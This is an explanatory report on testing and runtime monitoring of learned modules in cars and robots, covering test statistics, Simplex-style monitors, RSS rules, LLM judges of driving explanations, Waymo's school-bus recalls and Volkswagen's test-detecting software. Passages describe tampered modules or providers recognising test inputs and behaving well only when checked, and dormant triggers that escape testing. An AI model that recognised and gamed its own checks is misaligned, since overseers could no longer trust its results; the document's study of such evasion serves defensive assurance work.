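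A car can apply the same rules to live pictures, for which no stored answer exists. It could brighten the current frame slightly, run the steering network again and check that the angle has barely changed. At 30 frames per second, one extra run each second adds about 3% to the network's computation. Some researchers have monitored driving networks in this way. Some rules that look obvious are not safe to use. Mirroring the picture should reverse the steering angle, but it also puts the car on the wrong side of the road, where a different angle may be correct. A disagreement between two outputs shows that something is wrong, but not which output to trust.

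### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose a module fails in a fraction p of the scenes from which the engineers draw their tests. If the tests are independent, the module passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a module passes all 300 tests, p_max is just under 1%. A module that failed in 1% of scenes would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. A single failure would raise p_max to about 1.6%. The engineers have to choose the number of tests in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 300 straight passes, even from a bad module.

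A failure rate of 1% would be far too high for a pedestrian detector, because a robotaxi that passed 200 pedestrians a day could overlook two of them. To bring the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the module would have to pass 3 million tests. At 30 tests per second, 300 tests take ten seconds, which a driver might tolerate at start-up. Three million take about 28 hours, so tests on that scale belong at the factory.

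Rare faults are hard to find for the same reason. If a fault affects 1 scene in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests reveal it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 tests. A car that starts four times a day and runs one test at each start would take about 20 years to run them all.

A fleet can find a fault much sooner than a single car can if every car has the same fault, for example because the manufacturer released a bad update. If 100,000 cars each run four tests a day, about 40 of the 400,000 tests should reveal the fault on the first day. This works only if the cars test different scenes. If they all draw from the same 1,000 stored scenes, there is a 90.5% chance that none of these scenes triggers the fault, in which case the fleet will never find it, however often the cars repeat the tests. Testing across the fleet also doesn't help if an intruder has altered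 only one car.

### Tests that resemble one another

All these figures depend on the tests being independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from a ten-second recording are close to a single test, because they show the same street in the same light. Altered versions of one stored scene have the same weakness. A thousand scenes with a hundred variations each therefore provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent tests would.

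Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model to show how much this matters. It has two parameters, the failure rate p and the probability c that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n passes in a row is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If c equals p, a failure says nothing about the next test, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The closer c is to 1, the more the failures cluster. For a module that fails in 1% of scenes, the formula gives these results:

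| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 300 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent tests) | 4.9% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 99% |

In the last row, every test has the same result as the first, so a million tests would prove no more than one.

An assessor rarely knows c, so Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in a system that is consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs, including some doubt that test results are independent. They take their target failure rate, 1 in 10,000, from a safety system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. In their examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As the system passes more tests, this lowest confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero.

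This happens because a very long run of passes is unlikely for almost any independent failure rate above zero. Eventually, a better explanation for the run is that the tests are all alike or that the judge misses failures. For example, a car simulator that always reported "stopped in time" would also produce a perfect record.

The falling curve is a worst case, and an assessor doesn't have to adopt it as their own opinion. It also assumes that the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. Salako and Zhao's early results suggest that the effect is much smaller if the assessor gives that possibility some weight. The companion paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming independence sometimes makes little or no difference and is sometimes dangerously optimistic. For a car, the practical response is to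 collect scenes from many roads, seasons and times of day, and to include some faulty modules to check that the judge rejects them.

### Tests that an intruder can recognise

The formulas also assume that the module behaves the same in a test as in any other scene. This holds when the fault is a failing memory chip, because the chip cannot react to being tested. The random-looking patterns in StradVision's patent are suitable for such faults. But an intruder might alter the module so that it behaves well whenever it is tested, and then even 3 million passes would not show how it behaves on the road.

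Keeping the individual pictures secret may not prevent this. Hoque and colleagues studied a dishonest cloud provider that tries to recognise test pictures and answers them with a stored copy of the original network. When the provider knew which fingerprinting method the tester used, it recognised on average between 96% and 100% of test pictures it had never seen before.

Part of the problem is unavoidable. Let Δ be the difference between the share of test pictures whose labels change after tampering and the same share for ordinary pictures. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible method of telling the two kinds apart has an accuracy of at least

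(1 + Δ)/2

if both kinds count equally. For the steep-boundary pictures, Δ was 0.423, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 71%. The provider did better than this minimum because the pictures also contained traces of the way they were made. The 2018 method had the smallest Δ, 0.059, but the provider still recognised nearly all of its pictures.

This made fingerprints less effective than ordinary photographs. To have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, a tester needed 221 ordinary photographs, but from 2,589 to more than 700,000 fingerprints, depending on the method. Fingerprints remained more effective in a case where the provider had prepared for the wrong method, and the tester needed only 66 of them. Hoque and colleagues also designed pictures that were harder to recognise, but tampering changed the labels of these pictures hardly more often than those of ordinary photographs.

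The experiments used image classifiers on cloud servers, whereas a car's trusted component has more control over what the module sees. Designers can still apply the findings by using ordinary traffic scenes to test for tampering, and enough of them to make up for their lower sensitivity.

Choosing tests at random and replacing them regularly makes tampering harder to hide. Suppose an intruder has recorded all the stored tests and prepared the module for them, and the manufacturer then replaces half of them. If the car picks ten tests at random, the chance that all ten are old is about 1 in 1,000. But the new tests reveal the tampering only if one of them contains a scene in which the altered module responds incorrectly. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some deliberately planted faults escape every practical test based only on a module's inputs and outputs.

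## Monitoring a learned module on live data

A runtime monitor has to check a learned module without a known correct answer for the current camera frame, unlike a stored test, where engineers know in advance where the pedestrian is. The monitor can apply a rule, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, or compare the module's output with a second source of information, such as the raw lidar points. It can also estimate how likely the module is to be wrong, usually with another learned model.

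### A simple controller in reserve

Many monitors follow a pattern called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the abilities of the other.

For example, a program can sort a list with a fast but unproven routine and then check whether the result is in order and still contains the same items. If not, it sorts the list again with a slow routine that engineers have proved correct. The final result is always right, and the program is usually fast.

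A car cannot check its results in this way, because the result of a bad command may be a collision. The monitor has to judge the command before the car carries it out. Lecture slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, divide the system into a complex, high-performance part, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and the logic that checks safety and switches between them. With a learned controller as the complex part, each round looks like this:

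```
command = learned_controller(state)
next    = worst state the command could lead to by the next check

if the simple controller can still recover from next:
    carry out the command
else:
    hand control to the simple controller
```

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 2 m/s. Its simple controller only brakes, at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor checks the robot ten times per second. If it rejected commands only at distances below 2 metres, it would still approve a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² from 2.05 metres away. By the next check, the robot would be 1.85 metres from the shelf and moving at 2.1 m/s, and it would need 2.2 metres to stop. To ensure that the robot can still stop in time, the monitor has to reject this command at any distance below 2.41 metres.

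The safe region is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. If the simple controller is weak, this region is small and the monitor often interrupts the learned controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a way to design simple controllers with the largest possible safe region and a guaranteed deadline for recovery. Earlier design methods guaranteed only that the machine would recover eventually, so a robot two metres from a shelf could still hit it before recovering.

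The calculation also assumes that the machine responds as expected, but it may not if its brakes are worn. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore also switches in response to an uncertainty monitor, so that the system can handle physical failures as well as software faults.

### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules in mathematical form that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a rule for the gap between two cars in the same lane. The gap has to be long enough for the rear car to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

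d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during ρ and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. If the result is negative, any gap is long enough.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep.

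Most of this distance comes from the assumption that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. If both brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres is enough. If the rear car manages only 3 m/s² because its tyres are worn, it needs 58.8 metres, and a monitor still set to 4 m/s² will accept gaps up to 18 metres too short.

### When the monitor trusts a faulty detector

The rule also needs the actual gap, and in many cars this number comes from a learned detector. If the gap is 36 metres and the detector reports 45, the monitor does not trigger braking. If the detector misses the car in front, the monitor has no gap to check.

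Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured how perception errors affect safety in a driving simulator. They combined three controllers, each with an RSS braking rule, with three road shapes and six kinds of weather. When the controllers received exact positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. When the positions came from two neural networks that processed camera images, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in 45 scenarios. Only the nine scenarios with clear skies were safe. The researchers chose severe weather and used a small object detector, so these figures do not show how often real cars fail. But the controllers and braking rule were the same in both sets of runs, so perception caused the failures.

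They then tried to correct the perception errors. From three hours of simulated driving, they collected 5,000 pairs of reported and true positions and trained another network to estimate which true positions could have produced each reported one. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these estimates. If the detector reports 45 metres and the estimates run from 34 to 48, the car drives as if the gap were 34.

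This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues proved that the method preserves safety if the estimates always include the true state and the controller is safe with perfect perception. In the other 12 scenarios, the estimates did not include the true state. The estimates included the true state 91.2% of the time on data that the network had not seen in training.

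### Perception Simplex

A monitor can avoid the detector's mistakes by processing the sensor data independently. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of the person.

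The monitor detects which parts of the road are occupied without classifying what occupies them, because that is enough to avoid a collision. An object's height matters only if the car could pass underneath it, as with an overhead sign. This task is simple enough for Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the obstacle points. It takes 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a small embedded computer.

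Engineers can analyse the geometry of this algorithm in a way that is not yet possible for a large neural network. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The algorithm then detects an obstacle 50 centimetres tall from 40 metres away, and one 30 centimetres tall from 20 metres. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from 83 km/h, but within 20 metres only from 56 km/h. The smallest obstacle that the car must be able to avoid therefore determines its maximum speed.

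While the car drives, the monitor compares the obstacles it detects with those the learned detector reports. If the detector has missed one that the car could hit, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop. The guarantee holds if the sensors and brakes work and every obstacle is either stationary or a vehicle moving away. It does not cover the cyclist crossing the road in front of the example car.

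### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked vehicle that the car would have passed safely. A learned lane detector could supply it, but Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, they work out when a monitor can use such an output without losing its guarantee.

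Whether the monitor may use the lane detector depends on how faults spread from one module to another. It may do so if neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the monitor still has correct lanes and its own lidar obstacle detections, so it can prevent a collision.

The obstacle detector's monitor must not use a module that supplies data to the detector. If a learned filter that cleans up the images erased a pedestrian by mistake, a monitor using the same filtered images could miss the pedestrian too. Bansal and colleagues also exclude modules that use the detector's output, such as the planner, because this would create a circular flow of information that their proof does not cover.

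The guarantee applies only when the lane detector is right. If the lane and obstacle detectors fail together, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe driving, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both detectors fail, the probability of unsafe driving is

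without a monitor: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

with Perception Simplex: f₁

with Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.4, these probabilities are 60%, 20% and 36%. For example, the lane detector might place a stalled car in the next lane when it is straight ahead. Perception Simplex would brake for the car, but the newer monitor would only release the throttle.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. However, two detectors that do not use each other's outputs can still fail for the same reason, for example if both depend on the same camera and thick fog obscures its view.

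When the planner proposes an unsafe path, the monitor can also send it the position of the missed obstacle and request a new path. The monitor brakes only if the new path is unsafe too. Every action the car carries out either has passed the monitor's check or is the monitor's own safe action. The car therefore stays safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and the car always has a safe action that leaves it with another one afterwards.

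The researchers tested lane information in a simulator, in clear weather and without other traffic. They made the learned driving system ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each configuration ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone always hit it, and neither monitor allowed a collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no configuration caused a collision, but the car completed only one of ten journeys with Perception Simplex, compared with seven with the monitor that used lane information. The successful journeys took about 15 seconds. The learned system alone took 10.5 seconds, but it exceeded the speed at which the guarantee holds.

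In a separate simulator test, the planner received the position of the missed obstacle and had to find a way around it. It completed 29 of 39 journeys. The two directions of communication have not yet been tested in the same car.

### Dangers that a rule leaves out

Even with perfect perception, a rule covers only the dangers that its designers included. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions that caused it to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its travel budget. Three monitors that checked only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. The car could, for example, enter a restricted area without coming near another vehicle.

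Tsai and Hariri then built a monitor that also used the checkpoints, the restricted areas and the remaining budget. It predicted where each instruction would lead and rejected the instruction if the mission could no longer succeed from there. The share of successful missions rose from 44% to 73%, and the monitor detected the fault in 59% of the runs.

### Predicting a collision

A learned monitor can look for signs of danger that nobody has written into a rule. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small neural network on the internal signals of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The network estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Its inputs are the detected obstacles, their predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands from the current frame and the previous nine. Each estimate takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

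They tested it in simulation on a motorway where other cars cut in and at a junction without traffic signals. The car collided in 25 of the 100 motorway test runs and 92 of the 177 junction runs. The researchers used safe runs to set each monitor's threshold, aiming for false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe frames. The table shows the share of dangerous frames each monitor detected at these thresholds.

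| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS distances | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye's network | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

The first two monitors are rules that used positions from Apollo's own perception, so errors in those positions could make the monitors wrong too. An RSS rule identifies gaps that would be too short if the front car braked hard, even when no collision is about to happen. SelfOracle is a learned monitor that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unlike those in SelfOracle's training data.

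At a false alarm rate of 5%, most alarms on the motorway were false because only 2.7% of the frames were dangerous. Out of 10,000 frames, 270 would be dangerous. The network would detect about 127 of them and raise about 487 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. In ordinary traffic, where collisions are much rarer, nearly all alarms at this setting would be false.

The car can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. At the 5% setting, the network raised at least one alarm before 81.3% of the motorway collisions, but it raised ten in a row before only 34.7% of them. It raised ten in a row before 72.1% of the collisions at the junction. Requiring three in a row gave an average warning of 2.3 seconds for the motorway collisions that the network detected and 2.5 seconds for those at the junction.

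Whether this is early enough depends on the speed and the road. A car heading for a stationary obstacle at constant speed v can still stop if the warning comes at least t + v/(2a) seconds before the collision, where t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the minimum warning time is about 2.0 seconds on a dry road (a = 8 m/s²) and 3.8 seconds on a wet road (a = 4 m/s²).

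To improve the network, Cheng and colleagues searched for simulated situations that it misjudged and retrained it on the results. At the 5% setting, the share of dangerous frames it detected rose from 47.0% to 53.9% on the motorway and from 76.3% to 77.6% at the junction. All training happens before deployment, and the weights are then frozen.

A learned monitor needs as much testing as the module it watches. Across three training runs, the original network's detection rate on the motorway at the 1% setting averaged 17.6%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so two networks built the same way may differ greatly. As with stored tests, showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of collisions would take hundreds of independent collisions.

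### Comparing images with reference pictures

Some robots have no list of objects and positions to apply rules to. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses reference pictures instead. A pretrained neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. To define "the gripper is empty", an engineer supplies a few pictures of an empty gripper. The monitor treats the statement as true if the live image's embedding is within a threshold distance ε of the nearest reference embedding.

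The engineer can combine such statements with "always", "eventually" and "until", for example to require that a robot keeps hold of an object until it reaches a box. In one of the paper's examples, the gripper must always stay empty, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth is above the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, because the robot has grasped the object in that frame.

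The choice of threshold determines how many events the monitor misses. Kapoor and colleagues offer a method that limits the misses. They take n recorded runs and note the greatest distance in each run at which the statement was really true. They then sort these distances and use the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 runs and an α of 0.1, k is 18. In a new run, there is then at least a 90% chance that the monitor recognises the statement in every frame where it is true. The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A change of lighting in the factory could invalidate it.

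In a simple simulated navigation task, this threshold raised the share of frames in which the monitor correctly recognised that the robot had reached its goal from 83% to 93%, but it also raised the share of the monitor's reports that were wrong from 13% to 21%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor's verdicts were correct in 94% of cases on average, compared with 57% for a general vision-language model. The monitor identified the correct order of the steps in four of five recordings. In the fifth, the encoder's representations of the different steps were too similar.

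### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

Some driving models, such as Alpamayo 1.5, output both a proposed path and a text explanation of the manoeuvre. Alpamayo 1.5 is an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. A monitor can check whether the path matches the text. Like a metamorphic relation, this check compares two outputs and does not require a known correct output.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged the texts by hand and found a third unreliable. Most of these mentioned something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match their paths. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

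To automate the comparison, the researchers gave the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, which rated how well the two matched. The coordinates alone were misleading on bends. In one scene, the text described a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original direction because the road curved. Adding the lane's position made it clear that the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the text described.

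With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane information raised the number of mismatches detected from 18 to 21 out of 26 and reduced false alarms from 15 to 4 out of 74. Used as a warning of danger, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, because many mismatches are harmless. In a second collection of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, it typically flagged 7.

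Alpamayo produces a new path ten times per second, faster than most of the judges can check them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds, during which Alpamayo would produce about 38 paths. Jev 1.14, a model that chooses an answer without writing text, took about a tenth of a second but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that the monitor may not need to check every path, since successive paths overlap by several seconds.

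On the road, nobody would first remove the unreliable third of the texts. The text and the path also come from the same model, so if Alpamayo fails to detect a cyclist, it may describe a clear road and plan a path straight ahead, and the two will match. A lidar monitor such as Perception Simplex could detect a missed obstacle, at least a stationary one.

### NVIDIA's safety systems

According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, its vehicle safety system, Halos, pairs the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". The page does not explain what these checks measure or when they intervene. Yu and colleagues independently tested the driving model, but without NVIDIA's checks. Across their 150 examples, 17 paths were unsafe. They chose the scenes for variety, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, but it gives an idea of the errors the checks would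 have to detect.

NVIDIA's announcement of Halos for Robotics describes automated forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's own safety sensors often misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles, which slows it down or stops it. Cameras mounted in the warehouse therefore feed a learned system that tracks people and vehicles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, this system switches off the forklift's own safety functions. It switches them back on as soon as a worker enters the area.

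A separate monitor checks the cameras for blocked views, lost connections and scenes unlike those in the training data. If steam covers a lens or a light goes out, the forklift's own safety functions turn back on. The program that makes these decisions runs on an isolated part of the chip with its own power supply and clock, so a fault in the main processor should not affect it. The system also discards events that arrive too late.

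This reverses the usual roles in Simplex, because a learned module decides when to switch off the simple protection. If the monitor detects a failed camera, the forklift only slows down. But if the camera works and the learned system misses a worker in the loading area, the forklift's own protection stays off. NVIDIA reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has checked the safety concept for this example. The announcement gives no figures for missed workers or false alarms.

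## Why neither check replaces the other

In the claims of Jantz and Seltzer's patent, the arbiter gets only a signature check and the learned modules get only a behavioural check. A manufacturer could also run both checks on the same part. Someone could defend either arrangement by saying the car "needs both checks", but the two rest on different arguments.

### Two arguments for pairing the checks

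The matching argument gives each part the check that suits it:

1. A code check needs a reference digest that the software should match.
2. Static code has such a reference between authorised updates, but a module that keeps learning does not.
3. A behavioural check needs only a statement of which outputs are acceptable, and engineers can write one for a module that keeps learning.
4. The static code should therefore get a code check, and the learned module a behavioural check.

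This supports the patent's arrangement as long as the module learns in use. If its weights stay frozen, the manufacturer can sign them too, and by the same reasoning every part would get a code check instead of a behavioural one. The argument also does not show that the check suited to a part is enough for that part.

The blind-spot argument is about a single part:

1. Some faults leave the software's bits unchanged, so a code check misses them.
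2. Some changes to the bits leave the outputs acceptable in every test, so a behavioural check misses them.
3. Both can happen to the same part.
4. Running both checks on that part therefore detects faults that either check alone would miss.

This argument applies to an arbiter as much as to a frozen detector, because it doesn't depend on whether anything learns. It shows only that the additional check would detect something. The manufacturer still has to decide whether that detection is worth the extra start-up time and false alarms. If a module changes too often for a code check, only the matching argument remains.

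The argument that each check has a blind spot holds only if faults of both kinds are real or at least plausible. The table gives an example for each combination of code and behaviour.

| | Acceptable behaviour | Unacceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact code | A released detector locates a cyclist to within half a metre | Waymo's robotaxis drive past stopped school buses |
| Modified code | A steering controller contains malicious code that is not yet active | An intruder has reversed the arbiter's rule for pedestrians |

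A code check distinguishes the two rows of the table, and a behavioural check distinguishes the two columns. Either check should detect the reversed rule for pedestrians. The machine can fail only the behavioural check in the school bus case, and only the code check in the case of inactive malicious code.

### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past while the lights were still flashing. The cars were running Waymo's own release, so a signature check would have accepted the software.

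Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

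A behavioural test would have revealed the fault only if it ran long enough. The car could have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then continued past a school bus. NHTSA began to investigate on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By 17 November, Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles, and in December it declared a formal recall. The company counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

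NHTSA opened another inquiry on 6 November 2026, this time into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

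Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation.

Investigators have not yet determined what caused the later incidents, but at least one involved a person's mistake. The US accident investigation agency NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a message to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Neither a signature check nor a test of the car's own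 modules would cover the agent's mistake. Engineers would have to test the car and remote assistance together, including what the car does after a wrong answer.

Similar problems have occurred away from school buses. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

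### Malicious code that waits

For the opposite case, suppose an intruder adds a few instructions to a steering controller that do nothing until a particular sequence of ten sensor readings occurs. If each reading can have 16 values, there are 16¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, and engineers testing 1,000 per second would need about 35 years to try them all. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right sequence.

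A signature check would still detect the added instructions. It also rejects harmless changes, such as a mechanic's unauthorised repair of a bug. The operator will probably want to know about these too, because they show that somebody was able to change the controller.

### Could enough testing replace the code check?

If engineers could test every input, they wouldn't need to know whether the code had changed, because any dangerous change would show up in the results. They can do this for some small programs. A function with two 8-bit inputs and no memory has only 65,536 possible inputs, which take about a minute to test at 1,000 per second. They can't do it for the steering controller, because its output also depends on earlier readings. Even 35 years of testing could not rule out a trigger 11 readings long. Testing every possible picture is also impossible, because a single 640 by 480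 pixel colour picture can take 256⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than two million digits.

A more practical approach is to predict what the controller should do and compare the prediction with what it does. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021), in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, tried this with industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start pumps in factories. Many of these controllers lack protected hardware for attestation, and their manufacturers are often unwilling to give access to the built-in software.

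The researchers used a scaled-down water treatment plant with six controllers, 36 sensors and 30 valves, pumps and other actuators. They translated each controller's program into Python, ran the translation on random inputs and trained a neural network to predict the resulting commands. A separate device can feed the network the same inputs as the real controller and raise an alarm if the controller's commands differ from the network's predictions.

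After training on 90,000 examples per controller, each network predicted at least 99.3% of the commands correctly. On four hours of recordings from the real plant, five of the six networks had false alarm rates of 0.4% or less. The sixth had a rate of 23.9% because it mispredicted the command for one common combination of inputs. Retraining reduced its rate to 0.01%. A rate of 0.4% would still produce about 14 false alarms an hour if the device made one comparison per second.

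To test detection, the researchers made 120 altered versions of the programs, each with one random change. The networks detected all 120. However, the researchers had kept an altered version only if its commands differed from the original's on at least one of up to 5,000 random inputs. This filter would have discarded about 99.5% of changes that took effect on only one input in a million. They then tested the networks only on inputs where the commands differed. The result therefore shows that the networks can recognise a wrong command when a controller issues it, but not that they can detect the change beforehand. Chen and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their method.

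An attacker has to change the commands eventually to cause physical damage. In a water plant, an alarm when the commands change may be early enough, because a motorised valve takes about eight seconds to open or close. But a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the first second after a wrong steering command. A signature check could detect altered code before the car sets off.

An attacker could also try to make the network predict the same wrong command that the altered controller issues by manipulating the sensor readings. In experiments, manipulations of up to 10% produced a particular wrong prediction in only 1.6% of cases.

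The networks learned from the original programs, so they also learned any mistakes in them. If an original program leaves a pump running after its tank is empty, the network will predict that behavior and raise no alarm. The method is useful for old controllers that can't support a code check, but it doesn't test whether the original program was safe.

### Could hashes or proofs replace behavioural checks?

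If a manufacturer keeps the weights frozen, it can hash the entire system, including the code, weights and settings. If the car's digest matches the one for the tested release, the factory's test results also apply to the copy in the car. But those tests are behavioural checks, so the hash does not replace them. In Waymo's case, all 3,067 vehicles could have had matching digests and the same fault.

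A matching digest also does not rule out a faulty processor that miscalculates an intact network's outputs. Conditions on the road may also have changed since the factory tests, for example because a city has bought buses with a new kind of stop arm.

A formal proof can replace tests of the property it covers, but the car still needs a code check to show that the proof applies to its copy of the program. For a learned module, it may be impossible to produce the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to stay on a taxiway. A full proof would need a mathematical model of the network, the camera and everything that can affect the picture, such as changes in the light. The researchers consider this infeasible.

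They also note that such networks usually have no formal specification, because engineers train them on labelled examples. To prove that a car always waits for school buses, someone would first have to define, in terms of pixels, what counts as a school bus with its stop arm out.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

Software can also pass both checks because its manufacturer designed it to pass. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

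Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's explanation that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody has to steer.

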